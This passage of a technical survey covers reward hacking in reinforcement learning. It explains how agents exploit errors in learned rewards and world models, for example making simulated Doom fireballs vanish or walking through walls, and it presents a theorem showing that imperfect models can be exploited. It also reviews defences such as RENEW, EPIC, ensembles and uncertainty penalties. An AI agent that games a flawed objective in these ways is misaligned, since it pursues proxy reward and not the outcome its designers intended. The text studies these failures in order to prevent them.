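The robot learns to work fast. New labels for the fast policy's cups lower the reward for the latent they share with the careful policy's cups, but they can't make the careful policy the best choice. If each placed cup earns a positive reward v, the fast policy earns 10v for its ten cups and the careful policy earns 5v for its five. If v is negative, the robot does best by placing no cups.

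A learned reward function can also give the wrong reward when its input contains all the information it needs. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict an expert's true rewards in a grid world from 11 × 11 grey images. The expert earned 1 for reaching a goal block and covering it, but the network learned to output about 1 when no goal block was visible. This matches the true reward on the expert's data, because the block disappears from view when the agent stands on it. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the network still output nearly 1. If some object in the world removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on this reward would head for that object.

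A dynamics model can predict latents that no real image produces. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a VAE and a recurrent dynamics model on 10,000 random games of a Doom level in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained a policy entirely inside the model, where it earned one point for each step it survived. In early experiments, the policy found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. When the model had little randomness, a policy survived 2,060 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 196 in the real game, where a random policy survived 210. The scoring rule was correct, so the overestimate came from the model's predictions.

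*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which trains a policy purely in imagination to maximise a learned reward. All of these errors can occur together in such a system.

### Imperfect models and inverted rankings

A more accurate dynamics model reduces the problem, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy short of perfection rarely removes it. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the learned model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

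J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Exploitation means the model ranks at least two policies in the wrong order. If policy A survives 900 steps in the real game and policy B survives 200, but the model predicts 1,100 for A and 2,000 for B, an agent that optimises the predicted survival time will choose B, the worse policy.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in the order of their real returns, or all policies earn equal returns in the model or all earn equal returns in reality. Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one.

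The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise J and Ĵ. If these directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical. The same argument applies to two reward functions in one environment, which covers reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022. A learned reward that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true one therefore reverses the order of some pair of policies.

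The reversal may be tiny, so the paper also gives a guarantee against large ones. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as total variation distance. No pair of policies has its ranking reversed by more than ε in both reality and the model if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the right side is 11, so γ can be at most about 0.91. With γ = 0.99 and the same δ, the formula rules out only reversals larger than about 50, although no policy's return can exceed 100. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers this limit to about 9.

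These results assume finitely many states and actions and an agent that sees the full state. Continuous latents violate the first assumption, single camera images violate the second, and the paper leaves both cases to future work. The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. Whether training finds it depends on the algorithm, the starting policy and how long the agent trains.

### RENEW: repairing the model with comparisons

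People can often see that an imagined sequence is impossible, even when they couldn't demonstrate the right behaviour. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) uses this ability to repair dynamics models instead of rewards. The labeller chooses the more realistic of two transitions, not the more successful one. A labeller asked about success might choose a transition in which the imagined agent exploits the model by walking through a wall to reach its goal sooner.

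RENEW starts from a pretrained dynamics model with three copies and works as follows:

1. It measures how much the copies disagree about each starting state and draws states in proportion to this disagreement.
2. From each state, it takes a random action and samples two or more possible next states from the model.
3. The labeller picks the most realistic one.
4. The model trains to make the preferred transition more probable, and the process repeats.

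The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the log-probability of a transition in place of the summed reward. If the model gives the realistic transition a probability of 0.2 and the walk through the wall 0.6, it predicts that the labeller will choose the realistic one with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the realistic transition relative to that of the walk through the wall.

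Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared RENEW with the same method applied to evenly drawn starting states. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted transitions in simulated mazes was:

| Maze | Pretrained model | Evenly drawn states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

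In the two larger mazes, the confidence intervals of RENEW and the simpler version overlap. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons lowered the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.026 with RENEW. With evenly drawn states, the error rose to 0.043, perhaps because training overwrote predictions that were already right. On two control tasks with continuous states, drawing states evenly did better than RENEW when both methods had the most training updates.

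Learning dynamics from comparisons takes a lot of data. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they used a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions gave. A program that knew the true next state made all the comparisons, and none of the tasks used camera images. The experiments also measured prediction error, not the return of a policy trained in the repaired model, so they don't show directly that agents stop exploiting that model.

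### Comparing reward functions directly

If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, a researcher can compare it with the learned one without training any policy. The comparison should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as doubling the reward or adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this purpose. It first replaces each reward R with

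C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the expectation is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any added Φ cancels in this expression. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

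For a reward that depends only on the new image, the conversion just subtracts a constant, so ρ is the ordinary correlation between learned and true rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut for rewards from CLIP. The shortcut makes the distance easy to compute for images, but the result depends on which images are used. In the cup example, the distance is 0.16 on the labelled images. If half of the images show cups placed by the fast policy and the other half show empty shelves, the correlation falls to 0.23 and the distance rises to 0.62.

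Gleave and colleagues tested this dependence in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. They computed distances in the original maze from three sets of transitions, then trained new agents on each reward in a maze with the wall moved:

| Reward | Random policy's data | Expert's data | Mixture | True return in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −6.6 |
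| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | < 0.001 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, small distances corresponded to good policies. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to mislead agents. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is larger than at the goal. The expert's data almost never includes that spot, so the two rewards look identical on that data, but an agent optimising Mirage goes straight to the spot.

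A small distance D also limits how much return an agent can lose, which is at most 16·K·‖R‖₂·D/(1 − γ). K grows when the best policies visit transitions that are rare in the comparison data, and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. With K = 1, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if D is below 1/16 (about 0.06).

EPIC can measure how well a reward model generalises, but it needs the true reward for comparison, which nobody has outside benchmarks. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) used EPIC in five text-based environments and found that the error of trained reward models rose by 138% in new domains.

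### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Another check is to freeze the finished reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. In the original maze, the agents trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained on the finished rewards reached only −27.3 and −30.7, a problem that testing only the original agents would not have revealed.

McKinney and colleagues found that a learned reward can get worse even as the agent trained alongside it gets better. They learned rewards from comparisons for a simulated cheetah and varied how long the agent trained between rounds of labelling. Longer training improved that agent but lowered the true returns of new agents trained on its reward. With 8 million training steps in total, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they also showed bad and mediocre running. The researchers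 suspect that the reward learned over 8 million steps therefore gave little guidance to new agents that couldn't run yet.

These tests used positions and velocities. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of check with image-based rewards. McKinney and colleagues note that new agents failed there too, though perhaps for a different reason.

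A new agent can also succeed with a wrong reward. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent passes the test by reaching A, but chooses C over B if A is unavailable. An agent may also fail with a correct reward because its learning algorithm is weak. The result also depends on how long the agent trains. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents did nearly as well as possible on repaired rewards in three simulations, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance fell when agents trained for much longer than during the repair.

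### Looking at what the reward favours

With a decoder, a person can search for latents with high predicted reward, turn them into images and check whether they look right, much as ReQueST's users do during training. But the decoder can hide a fault. If the encoder gives intact and cracked cups the same latent, a decoder trained on squared error outputs their average. When 5% of the training cups have the same crack, the crack appears at a twentieth of its real contrast, so the person sees an intact cup and approves the reward. Michaud and colleagues mention a similar method that generates Atari screens to examine policies, but nobody seems to have measured how many faults in rewards people catch this way.

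A learned reward can be tested without a decoder by changing images in ways that shouldn't matter. DiTaR moved the camera and changed the lighting. Michaud and colleagues blurred small regions of Atari screens and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The ball had the largest effect in Breakout, and the score display, which changes when the player earns a point, had the largest effect in Seaquest. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier but left the Breakout reward unchanged.

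A large change in the reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. A policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward did about as well as one trained with the score visible. In the grid world, adding a second goal block changed the learned rewards completely, yet new agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Passing the test also proves little, since a reward that gives every image the same value would pass. The paper therefore needs a second test with changes that should alter the reward, such as replacing an intact cup with a cracked one. This would also reveal the merged latent, which is not visible in the decoder's output.

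### Which defences work against which failure?

Ensembles, penalties for leaving the training data and fresh labels each help against some of these faults:

| Defence | Encoder merges good and bad | Reward function misjudges a latent | Dynamics model imagines impossible latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average several reward models | no help if they share the encoder | helps where their errors differ | helps if their errors differ on these latents |
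| Penalise unfamiliar states | no help if the latent is familiar | helps outside the training data | helps if the model detects its own uncertainty |
| Label the agent's new behaviour | no help while the encoder stays fixed | helps where the labels reach | helps if people judge imagined clips or the model also retrains |

In the two-room world, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with the average of five. New policies trained on single networks varied widely, and many ended with almost no true return. With five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five networks divides the error's standard deviation by √5 ≈ 2.2. In the planning example at the start, that lowers the best unfamiliar plan's score from 3.2 to about 1.4, which is still higher than the familiar plans' scores.

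The two-room world had no images, and the nearest evidence from images is less encouraging. Bayesian REX's sampled rewards shared one encoder, and in Seaquest nearly all of them overvalued doing nothing. Ibarz and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which Atari clips to label, and this worked no better than choosing at random.

A penalty lowers the reward where the model is uncertain. Subtracting 3 from the reward of each unfamiliar plan in the example would lower the best one to about 0.2, so the planner would choose a familiar plan. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe three established versions for dynamics models. MOPO lowers the predicted return where an ensemble's predictions differ, MOReL stops an imagined sequence when uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers value estimates for unfamiliar states and actions. All three also discourage good behaviour that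 the data doesn't contain.

Adding randomness to the dynamics model has a related effect, because a policy can't rely on one precise error. *World Models* measured this on the image-based Doom task by varying the temperature, which sets how widely the sampled latents spread:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
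| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the policy did. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the policy trained in it survived more than five times as long in the real game as the one trained at the lowest temperature. Only the last column shows which temperature is best, so choosing it requires tests in the real environment.

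A method can also limit how long the agent optimises an uncertain reward. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for teaching robots one task after another, uses a classifier that recognises success from latent states as the reward in imagined sequences. Each sequence ends once the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90%, so the policy can't keep collecting reward. The researchers trained no reward for a second, less accurate world model because they didn't trust that model enough to optimise a policy inside it.

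Collecting new labels during training lets the reward model learn from the behaviour that optimisation produces. Ibarz and colleagues started with 500 labelled pairs of Atari clips, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, and added up to 6,300 more pairs from the agent's own play as it trained. The reward model learned from images, and the agents, which also received demonstrations, beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. A program generated most of the labels from the true score. The comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the benefit of labelling new behaviour, because the imitating agents received no labelled pairs at all.

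The dynamics model needs fresh data for the same reason. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains a robot policy in a world model that predicts both images and success. The updated policy then acts, and the world model is trained on the recordings, because a fixed model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. The old recordings need to stay in the training set too, because in the cheetah experiments the rewards that failed to teach a beginner were those trained mostly on a skilled agent's clips.
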